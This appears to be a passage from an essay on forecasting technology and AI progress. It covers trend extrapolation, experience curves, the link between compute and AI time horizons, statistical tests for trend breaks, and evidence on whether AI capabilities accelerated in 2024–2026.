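A short history also makes it hard to estimate the volatility, K. If the few available years happened to be calm, the forecaster will underestimate K and give too narrow a range. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated volatility, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5, 1.07 when m is 33, and infinite when m is 3.

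Measuring progress more often doesn't solve the main problem, which is estimating the drift. Under a random walk, the best estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. Five years of monthly data therefore give no better an estimate of the drift than five years of annual data, though they would help a forecaster measure volatility.

### Predicted and actual errors

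The actual errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that carry over, so that a good year tends to be followed by another. They added one parameter to the model, the share of each year's shock that recurs in the next, and set it at 0.63 for all technologies. The predicted errors then closely matched the actual ones for forecasts 3 to 20 years ahead. For forecasts one and two years ahead, the predicted errors were somewhat too small, though the difference was within the margin of chance.

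Some of this agreement is automatic, because the carry-over value, 0.63, was chosen to make the predicted errors match the actual ones. Estimating it directly from the individual series gave an average of about 0.25, a value statistically inconsistent with the size of the errors. But choosing one number could not by itself have produced the right growth in errors over 20 years, or the right spread of large and small errors. The errors also shrank about as much as the model predicts when the forecasts used more history, up to 16 yearly changes. If trends had often changed pace, old data would have been much less helpful.

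The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though few of the series were long enough to test this. The trends for some technologies changed abruptly, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes.

Farmer and Lafond used solar panels as their worked example. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Since 1980 the price had dropped by about 10% a year. They used 33 yearly changes to forecast prices up to 2030, when their formula gives a median of about 15 cents a watt and a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to just over a dollar. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, despite three decades of steady decline.

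### Trends against expert judgment

Farmer and Lafond did not compare their method with expert opinion, although they mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) made that comparison in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They checked old forecasts against what happened and recorded nine attributes of each one. Only the method and the distance into the future had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. However, events predicted by experts were more likely to happen eventually than those predicted by quantitative methods. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will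 happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

The Tauri Group, an analytics firm, ran a larger study for the US Defense Department in 2012. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts from numerical trends again did better than those from opinion, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which individual forecasts would succeed.

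These comparisons may make trend methods look better than they are. People extrapolate trends for technologies with good data, and those technologies may be the easiest to forecast by any method. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing, which were already visible in 1967 and which experts could use too.

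A fairer test gives both methods the same technologies and the same date. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way et al., 2021) compared experts' forecasts with forecasts from past trends for six energy technologies, checking both against actual 2019 costs. The trend-based forecasts had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Six technologies is a small sample, especially since the same policies and markets can push all their costs down together. Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote the study, gave a similar caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

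Experience curves, which relate cost to cumulative production rather than to time, forecast about as well as Moore's law in tests by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, 2013).

### How much of this carries over to AI?

The evidence supports starting a window forecast from a measured trend, with experts helping to judge which endpoints are plausible. There is less reason to expect the same accuracy, because most of these tests concern the cost of an established technology at a given date, while a window forecast estimates when AI will cross a threshold.

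Farmer and Lafond's solar example shows how different the two questions can be. They imagined a competing technology that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and had no tendency to get cheaper. Solar should catch up in about 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's price stayed exactly the same, their formula would put the chance that solar was cheaper at 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 90% only in 2045. The range extends 6 years before the middle date and 21 years after it, even though the uncertainty about log cost in any given year is symmetrical. This is because if progress is slow, solar takes much longer to close the price gap, which leaves more time for further bad luck.

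The time horizon needed for an Automated Coder is still a guess, whereas solar forecasters know what price solar power has to beat. The time-horizon scale may also change as researchers add harder tasks. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem with televisions, whose quality improved so much that the price of a set was a poor measure of progress. They expected that better units of measurement would have improved their forecasts.

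AI's short record is a more serious difference. METR's time-horizon trend starts with models from 2019, so it covers about as many years as each of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts used. But anyone who thinks the pace changed in 2024 or 2025 has only a year or two of data on the current pace, and new models every few weeks can't make up for the missing years. Expert judgment may not make up for them either. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a paper on a much slower-moving field, notes that experts are particularly poor at estimating the costs of young technologies.

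Measured by time horizons, AI is also improving faster than any technology in the sample. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only five improved by more than about 0.12 log units a year. The fastest was DNA sequencing, at 0.84 log units a year, a doubling time of about ten months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 to 7 months grows by 1.2 to 2.3 log units a year. Faster technologies in the sample were also more volatile, roughly in proportion to their speed. This makes it harder to forecast what level a fast-moving technology will reach by a given date. It need not make it harder to forecast when the technology will reach a given level, because the same error in level amounts to less time when progress is faster.

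The way Farmer and Lafond selected their technologies probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. They dropped 13 of the original 66 because the full record showed no significant improvement, which a forecaster could not have known partway through that record. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13. The remaining data came from whatever series they could find, and a technology that stalled early and disappeared from the market is unlikely to have left a long one. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so those series end before the oil shock of 1973.

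Farmer and Lafond checked their results by repeatedly discarding about half of the technologies at random, and the pattern of errors barely changed. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few technologies, but this check can't correct for technologies that were never in the sample. Restricting the test to improving technologies makes some sense for AI, which has improved so far. However, the 53 technologies were selected for significant improvement over their whole records, including the years that the hindcasts covered.

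## Do experience curves forecast better?

A Moore's-law-style forecast depends only on the date. If every chip factory had closed in 1970, the formula would still have predicted twice as many components per chip by 1971. An experience curve uses cumulative production instead of the date, so it predicts no further progress if production stops. The equivalent in AI uses computing power or research effort, which should improve forecasts if companies are about to change how fast they add either one.

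### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labor needed per airplane fell by the same fraction each time cumulative output doubled. In general form, Wright's law is

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly costs fall. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a b of about 0.32 means a 20% cut per doubling.

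Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and the latest one cost $100. The cost falls to $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. If the factory makes 1,000 units a year, it reaches those costs after one, three and seven years. Under Wright's law, costs therefore fall more and more slowly when output is steady, and only growing output can keep them falling at a constant yearly rate.

Early studies suggested that costs typically fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, attributed that figure to the choice of products studied. Their own estimates imply a fall of about 5% per doubling for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels and 44% for transistors.

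### Sahal's result

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law can be the same law. If cumulative production starts at P and grows exponentially at rate r, it equals P × e^(rt) after t years. Putting that into Wright's law gives

cost = a × (P × e^(rt))^(−b) = (a × P^(−b)) × e^(−brt)

The part in brackets is a constant, so the cost falls exponentially with time at rate b × r, just as in Moore's law. Solar panels fit this almost perfectly. Their cumulative production grew by 0.318 log units a year and b was 0.380, which implies that the price fell by 0.121 log units a year, the same as the measured decline.

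No one could tell from those data alone whether panels got cheaper because companies made more of them or because time passed. Booms and slumps in production don't help much to separate the two explanations, because cumulative production smooths them out. If production grows by about 10% a year, swings in the growth of cumulative production are less than a quarter as large as swings in the growth of production.

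### Tests against past costs

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was slightly worse, mainly over long periods, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law.

A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. It was flexible enough to fit the random noise in each short record. Forecasters who combine compute, data, staff and the date in one equation for AI progress run the same risk of overfitting.

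Lafond and colleagues repeated Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts for 51 of the same 53 technologies, this time testing Wright's law as well as Moore's law. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers gave it the large advantage of using actual production figures for the years being forecast. In most cases, the two laws' forecasts were off in the same direction by a similar amount.

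They also worked out how large the errors of an experience-curve forecast should be. For a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes,

variance of the error = σ² × (τ + F²/H)

Here σ is the typical size of a year's unexplained change in log cost, F is the total future growth in log cumulative production, and H is the sum of the squares of past yearly growth. If production always grows at the same rate, F²/H equals τ²/m, and the formula becomes the one Farmer and Lafond used for Moore's law. If future growth is twice as fast as past growth, F²/H is four times as large.

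For example, with five yearly changes of data and a σ of 0.15, a forecast five years ahead is typically off by a factor of 1.6 if production keeps growing at the same rate, 2.1 if the growth rate doubles and 1.5 if it halves. Faster growth takes production further beyond the range of the data, so any mistake about b causes a larger forecast error. The actual forecast errors were consistent with the theory once Lafond and colleagues allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year.

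*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, which found that trend methods beat experts on six energy technologies, used four statistical methods. Some related cost to installed capacity and others to time. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, according to CMCC. They underestimated progress, even when the amount of capacity the world would build was known. The researchers thought the likely reason was that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

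Experts may be more useful when they judge a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customization they needed. They then projected costs using the learning rates typical of technologies with similar ratings. For three energy technologies, 83–100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

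### Forecasts that depend on what people build

Forecasters can use an experience curve, unlike a date-based trend, to estimate what happens if people build faster. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used Wright's law to forecast the cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and the electrolyzers that make hydrogen. They compared three scenarios, in which the world abandons fossil fuels by about 2050, abandons them by about 2070, or keeps relying on them. Each technology follows the same experience curve in all three, but faster deployment moves it along the curve sooner. They estimated a roughly 80% chance that the fastest transition would cost less overall than staying with fossil fuels.

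Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 older projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a 23% reduction, while the actual reduction was 80%. Many models of this kind already used Wright's law, but their builders had added limits on deployment and floors below which costs could not fall. Solar costs have since fallen below several of those floors.

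In 2022 Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for cost floors, but one of them, Farmer, has since helped find some. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of wind and solar power into parts. Wind turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, hadn't fallen in almost three decades. Because those other costs make up a growing share of the total, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They found no such floor for solar. The time a job takes could level off in the same way if agents keep getting faster at coding but not at deciding what to build.

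Experience-curve forecasts for renewables have held up fairly well so far, with actual costs mostly within the 95% ranges. But Baumgärtner and Farmer still consider the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law an open question. The two laws' forecasts should soon diverge because deployment has to slow before around 2036, when wind and solar would provide all the world's useful energy at current growth rates. For solar power in 2050, Moore's law gives about $8 per megawatt-hour and Wright's law $12–15.

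### Does production cause the improvement?

Wright's law better predicts the effect of a change in production only if production itself lowers costs, but falling prices can also raise production. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year because of advances elsewhere, and buyers respond by purchasing 20% more each year. Cumulative production then doubles every 3.8 years, while the price falls by 33%. A chart of price against cumulative production would show a perfect experience curve, but a government that paid to double production would not lower the price any further.

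Statisticians would normally separate the two effects by adding the date to the equation. Sahal's result explains why this usually fails. Cumulative production and the date rise together so steadily that tiny changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

Weapons production in World War II helps avoid this problem because armies bought weapons out of need, not because prices had dropped. Production also didn't rise steadily over time, since orders grew and then collapsed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled 152 monthly series on labor productivity and cost data for more than 500 military products. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the next spring, yet the labor needed per car kept falling as cumulative output grew. Across the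 data, experience and time explained roughly equal shares of the fall in costs.

The average hides large differences between products, and the wartime records don't show how much of the effect came from workers learning on the job and how much from research that happened to grow with orders. Production is also not the only cause, because some technologies improve a great deal before anyone sells them. Way and colleagues accept that experience doesn't lower costs directly and treat it as an easily measured proxy for the effort that does.

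A forecaster who expects production to keep growing at its old rate doesn't need to know whether the experience curve is causal, because the forecast is the same either way. If the growth rate doubled, Wright's law implies that costs would fall twice as fast, while Moore's law implies no change. The wartime split suggests they would fall about 1.5 times as fast.

### Capability as a function of compute

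The nearest thing to Wright's law in AI is a scaling law, which relates a model's error to the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. The error tends to fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of these inputs. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes an engineer planning a language model as using Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft." (Tokens are the pieces of text a model trains on.)

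Novikov offers a simple explanation for the shape, using a model of a learner that masters situations as it meets them. If all situations are equally common, the learner's error shrinks exponentially. If a few are common and a great many are rare, further practice mostly repeats familiar cases, and the error follows a power law like Wright's. The model leaves out generalization, which is a serious omission for AI. Novikov also warns that different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit isn't enough to identify the mechanism.

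A scaling law for error still doesn't give a time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made that connection in three steps:

1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Ideas may get harder to find, so the growth rate of algorithmic quality settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.
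3. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, both sources of progress grow in proportion to the total.

The result is

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. The theory by itself would allow c to change as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has been constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. For OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so each doubling of research compute came with about one doubling of the horizon.

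Sahal's result applies here too. When compute and horizons both grow exponentially at steady rates, plotting horizons against compute gives no more evidence about causes than plotting them against the date. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family had nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so later algorithmic advances can't explain why the larger ones did better.

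Horizons rose roughly as a power of compute, at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. This is useful evidence that training compute matters, but it comes from only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. It also doesn't test the second step, in which experiments improve algorithms.

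### When the inputs change pace

The table shows how much the two methods' forecasts can differ, using the earlier example of a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. It gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one work-year if the growth rate of compute changes six months from now. The last column uses the wartime split and assumes that half of progress depends on compute and half would happen anyway.

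| Growth rate of compute after six months | Forecast from the date | Forecast from compute | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Halves | 20 months | 35 months | 25 months |
| Doubles | 20 months | 13 months | 16 months |

Slower compute growth delays forecasts of longer horizons more. Halving the growth of compute adds 26 months to the compute-based forecast for a horizon of ten work-years, compared with 14 months for one work-year. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues moved their forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. Progress is already ahead of the trend they started from. Even if today's horizon of a working week doubled only every seven months, it would reach one month in early 2028, before most of that slowdown.

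Forecasting from compute also requires a forecast of compute, and any error in it carries over to the predicted date. Companies plan their spending years ahead, so forecasting compute may be easier than forecasting capability directly, but the forecaster still has to decide whose compute to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that different reasonable definitions of experience gave materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. An AI company's compute is a poor measure of its inputs if it learns a lot from its rivals.

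Inputs other than compute may also matter. If compute alone shortened the doubling time from seven months to 3.6, Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that compute started growing almost twice as fast. Their main model leaves out research labor. In an extended version that includes it, the equation still holds if labor grows as fast as compute, but AI agents that can do research could make labor grow much faster. A forecast from compute alone is therefore least reliable near the end of the window, when agents take over more of the research.

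## How can one tell that a trend has broken?

Halving the doubling time halves the estimated time until horizons reach a work-year, so a forecaster who has just seen several fast releases has to decide whether they reflect a change of pace or chance. Economists call a change in the level or slope of a trend a structural break. They have developed tests for such breaks, mostly using series such as GDP, which have far more data points than any AI trend.

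### One line or two

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a break at a known date. The forecaster fits one straight line to all the points, then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

F = [(S1 − S2) ÷ 2] ÷ [S2 ÷ (n − 4)]

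S1 is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S2 is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of points. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second intercept and a second slope, and the 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines.

Suppose a company releases a model every three months and the true doubling time is always six months. Measured horizons scatter randomly around that trend. The table gives ten invented results, along with the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, which follows a straight line when the doubling time is constant.

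| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (hours) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 15 | 28 | 37 |
| Logarithm | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

A single line through the logarithms rises by 0.5 per release, which is the true six-month doubling time, and S1 is 0.54. With a split after the fifth release, the doubling time is 7.0 months before and 4.5 months after, and S2 is 0.186. So

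F = (0.354 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.186 ÷ 6) = 5.7

With ten points and no break, F exceeds 5.14 only 5% of the time and reaches 5.7 about 4% of the time. Many researchers would therefore call an F of 5.7 a significant acceleration. Here there was no break, so extending the newer line, which gives a work-year in 25 months instead of 36, puts the forecast off by almost a year.

### Searching for the date

The 4% figure assumes that the forecaster picked the date before looking at the data. Someone who looks first will pick the date where the trend seems to bend most. In the example, five dates leave at least three points on each side:

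| Split after release | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Each date has a 4% chance of producing an F of 5.7 by luck, so the chance that at least one of the five does is at most 20%. The true figure is lower because the dates share most of their data, but it is still at least about 8% because the earliest and latest dates rarely give false alarms together. To be sure of keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all five dates, the forecaster would need an F of 10.9.

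Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that researchers test every date and use the largest statistic, and Donald Andrews worked out the general theory in 1993, according to the survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). In the resulting Quandt–Andrews test, F must exceed a higher critical value than in a test of a single date chosen in advance. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives corrected critical values for long records. When two parameters can change, the 5% critical value is 3.0 for a test at the midpoint only, 5.9 for a search of the middle 70% of the record and 6.4 for a search of the middle 90%. These values are only a rough guide for time horizons, because AI records are short and the theory doesn't cover a regression on time itself.

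For short records, a bootstrap is safer. The researcher simulates many data sets without a break, runs the same search on each, and counts how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real data. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) searched for a break in a forecasting model of US GDP, using about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard long-record formula gave a probability of 0.8% that chance would produce such a large statistic, while a bootstrap gave 10.6%. The correction can matter for AI data too. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of AI research taste, kept a single trend line for one measure because the largest F, 7.2, had a bootstrap probability of 12%.

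The ordinary F test for a break in trend gives far too many false alarms when a researcher searches the data for the break date. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) simulated postwar US output with no break in its trend. The usual 5% critical value was 3.1, but a researcher who picked the date with the largest F needed 10.2. Using 3.1 after a search gave a false alarm in 98% of the simulations. In the real data, the largest F was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. Allowing for the search raised its p-value from 0.5% to over 40%.

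Searching for the break date explains only part of the rise in the critical value from 3.1 to 10.2. Even without a search, the correct value for a date in the middle of the record was 5.5, because output tends to stay above or below trend for several quarters. When Christiano simulated shocks that permanently changed the level of output, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the critical value after a search rose to 12.7. If lucky advances in AI are also permanent, the ordinary test will find too many breaks in AI trends.

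Choosing a date from the news doesn't solve the problem either. Economists often put a break in 1973 because of the oil shock, but 1973 came to look important because of the slowdown that followed. In Christiano's simulations, picking the best date from only the six years 1973–1978 raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 20%. A forecaster who sees a bend in an AI chart and then tests for a break at the nearest famous release makes the same mistake.

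A significant result may still leave the date of the break very uncertain. Hansen estimated that the possible GDP break came at the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval of three years, from 1979 to 1982. Another gave an interval of thirty years, from 1981 to 2011, which didn't include the estimated date.

### Several breaks and other ways to compare curves

A trend can break more than once. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes the standard method for this case, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed. The researcher first tests whether there are any breaks, then whether there are two rather than one, three rather than two, and so on, often up to a maximum of five. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that the method also requires a minimum distance between breaks so that each segment contains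 enough data. If each segment needs three points, ten points allow at most two breaks, and the three resulting lines would use six parameters to fit ten points.

Information criteria offer a quicker comparison. The most common one for this purpose, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), penalizes each extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

S is the model's sum of squared errors, p is its number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. In the ten-point example, the second line lowers the first term by 10.7 and raises the penalty by 4.6, or by 6.9 if the break date counts as a parameter. BIC therefore favors the imaginary break by 6.1 or 3.8 points. The penalty rises with the number of parameters but not with the number of dates the forecaster tried, so BIC gives little protection when a forecaster tries many break dates on a short record.

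Expanding-window cross-validation directly tests how well each curve predicts. The forecaster fits each curve to the early points, predicts the next one, adds that point to the data and repeats. This works for any kind of curve and penalizes overfitting without a penalty formula, as long as the forecaster chooses the break date using only the data available at each step.

Even this method picks the wrong model in the example. From the first eight releases, the single line misses the ninth by 0.63 doublings and the two-line model by 0.23. For the tenth, the errors are 0.31 and 0.25. The two-line model is closer both times, but its forecast for the eleventh release is 39% above the true trend, while the single line's forecast matches it exactly. Ruling out luck would take many more than two held-out points, which aren't available when the trend may have changed a year ago.

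### When the trend is a curve

Break tests compare one straight line with two, so they can give a significant result even when the trend is a smooth curve. For example, if ten evenly spaced points lie exactly on y = t², a single line leaves a squared error of 528, while two lines that split in the middle leave only 28. The F statistic is about 54, far above the usual critical values. A gentler curve of the same shape gives the same F, because both errors shrink in proportion.

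*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a trend accelerates smoothly, in any of a broad family of shapes, a break test on enough data will almost certainly find a break. A significant break test is therefore evidence against a constant pace, but it doesn't show that anything happened on the estimated date.

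The forecaster can instead test for curvature by adding a term such as t² or t × log(t) to the straight line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. Vera-Valdés did this for global temperatures from 1970 to 2025, after allowing for El Niño and solar activity. Both curves had a much better BIC than a straight line in all five data sets, by 30 to 106 points. The two curves had much closer BICs to each other, but one projected warming of about 2.0–2.2°C in 2050 and the other 2.2–2.4°C.

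A curve with a t² term fits the ten invented points about as well as the two lines do, and which has the better BIC depends on whether the break date counts as a parameter. The choice still matters for the window, because the two lines reach a work-year in 25 months and the curve in 20, compared with 36 for the single line. Extending the two lines assumes that the doubling time changed once and will now stay the same, while extending the curve assumes that it will keep falling. A forecaster who finds evidence of acceleration should calculate both, since the test that found the acceleration can't distinguish between them.

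### The last few points

The most recent break matters most to a forecast and is also the hardest to detect. Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the record out of the search for breaks, because a line fitted to only a few points is so uncertain that the test becomes misleading. The test then has little power to detect a change near the end of the record.

In the ten-point example, the points scatter around the trend by about 0.26 doublings, or 20%. If the true doubling time were six months, an estimate from the last three releases would typically fall between 4.4 and 9.5 months. The range would be 5.2 to 7.2 months with five releases and 5.7 to 6.4 months with all ten. A change of pace after the seventh release would have to be very large to stand out, because only three releases would reflect it.

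Hansen describes another test by Andrews, for a break near the end of a record. It compares the errors of the last few points with those of every earlier stretch of the same length. With three recent points and seven earlier ones, there are only five earlier stretches, too few to identify a one-in-twenty event.

Forecasters also tend to repeat their tests with every new release, which makes a false alarm more likely. Vera-Valdés reran the temperature test for each month from 1990 to 2025. After a correction for this repetition, three data sets still showed significant acceleration, but the corrected tests detected it six to seven and a half years later than the uncorrected ones. The delay for AI could be much shorter, since a change in pace might be large compared with the noise. But forecasters will still recognize a real break late if they demand enough evidence to avoid mistaking every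 fast release for one. A test that finds no break in the last six months is therefore only weak evidence that the pace is unchanged.

### A jump or a new pace

A change in level and a change in slope can look the same at first. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every six months, and the best model six months ago had a horizon of 10 hours. The trend predicts 20 hours today, but the newest model reaches 40.

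The 40-hour measurement is consistent with two explanations. One is a one-off jump, perhaps because a company trained an unusually large model. Growth would then continue at the old pace from a higher starting point, and the horizon would reach a work-year in 34 months, six months earlier than on the old trend. The other is that the doubling time fell to three months half a year ago, perhaps because AI began to speed up research. The horizon would then reach a work-year in 17 months.

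The Chow test doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope, because the line it fits after the break can differ from the earlier line in level, slope, or both. The forecaster can fit more restricted models to find out which change explains the data better. Two parallel lines allow only a jump, and two lines that meet at the break allow only a change of slope.

New data will usually distinguish a one-off jump from a change of pace better than either model can. After a one-off jump, the horizon should be about 57 hours in three months and 80 in six, compared with 80 in three months and 160 in six after a change of pace. The six-month figures differ by a factor of two, which is about four times the scatter in the ten-point example, so two or three more releases would often be enough to tell. Until then, a forecaster could reasonably give both explanations some probability and accept a wide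 range of dates, because one surprising model is weak evidence about the pace.

### How much old data to keep

Even if the forecaster decides that the pace probably changed, keeping some data from before the break can make forecasts more accurate, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Discarding all the earlier data removes the bias from the old pace but leaves so few points that the new estimate may be very noisy.

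In the simplest case, the forecaster estimates a growth rate by averaging quarterly changes. Their result then becomes

expected squared error = (share of old data × gap)² + σ² ÷ (number of quarters used)

The gap is the difference between the old and new growth rates, and σ is the typical size of the random part of a quarter's growth. Including old data increases the first term, the squared bias, and reduces the second, the variance.

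The table shows the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in doublings per quarter, after a large and a small change in the doubling time. It assumes four quarters of data since the break and a σ of 0.3 doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time fell from 6 to 4 months | Doubling time fell from 6 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters since the break | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 older quarter added | 0.143 | 0.136 |
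| 4 older quarters added | 0.164 | 0.117 |
| 12 older quarters added | 0.202 | 0.106 |

After the large change, the forecaster should discard nearly all the old data. After the small one, using the whole record reduces the typical error by almost a third, even though at most a quarter of the record's weight comes from data at the current pace. Pesaran and Timmermann found that old data are more useful when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the new data are noisier than the old.

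The formula requires the size and date of the break, which a forecaster doesn't know, so Pesaran and Timmermann simulated several practical methods on series of 100 to 200 observations. No method was always best. After a large break, estimating the date and using only later data worked well. For one small break, the best method that didn't rely on knowing the true date was pooling, which averages the forecasts made from each possible starting date. Estimated dates were often wrong. When that small break came at observation 25 of 100, the average estimate was 16. A method that estimated how much pre-break data to keep usually did slightly worse than discarding all of it, because its inputs were so uncertain.

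Pesaran and Timmermann preferred to estimate the break date and then use cross-validation to choose where the data for the forecast should start. Hansen concluded from the same simulations that complicated methods gain little, and he recommended splitting the record at the estimated break. He also said there was no good theory of how to forecast after breaks. Both recommendations rely on a reasonable estimate of the break date, which a record of ten or twenty AI models may not provide.

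Pooling seems the better default when an AI record is short and a break is suspected but unproven. In the ten-point example, the work-year is 36 months away on the full record and 25 months away on the newer line, so a simple average gives about 31. That forecast is off by five or six months whichever line is right, while choosing the wrong line would give an error of 11 months. Keeping the old data makes even more sense if the pace might return to its earlier level, because the old trend would then help predict the future.

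## Has AI progress changed speed?

Researchers have reported changes in the speed of AI progress in 2024, late 2025 and early 2026. Each change shows up on some measures but not others. A forecaster has more than two years of data at the current pace if only the 2024 change is real, but only a few months of data if the pace changed again in early 2026.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to 15. It warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. It also found that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

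A single straight line can look adequate for the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and fitted one line to the leading models, with a slope equivalent to about 13 points a year on today's scale. The paper also reported that the method can detect rapid accelerations, but a forecaster still has to compare the straight line with alternative trends.

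Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made that comparison with eight curves and four measures. The curves were a single straight line, a line that could bend at one date, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. RL rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to rank the curves by how well they forecast six months ahead.

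Three of the measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from math benchmarks. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The acceleration still appeared when Epoch AI filled in scores for the days between releases, which stops a rush of new models from looking like faster progress. But several of the steepening curves also did well on each measure, so the shape of the acceleration is much less certain than the fact that it happened.

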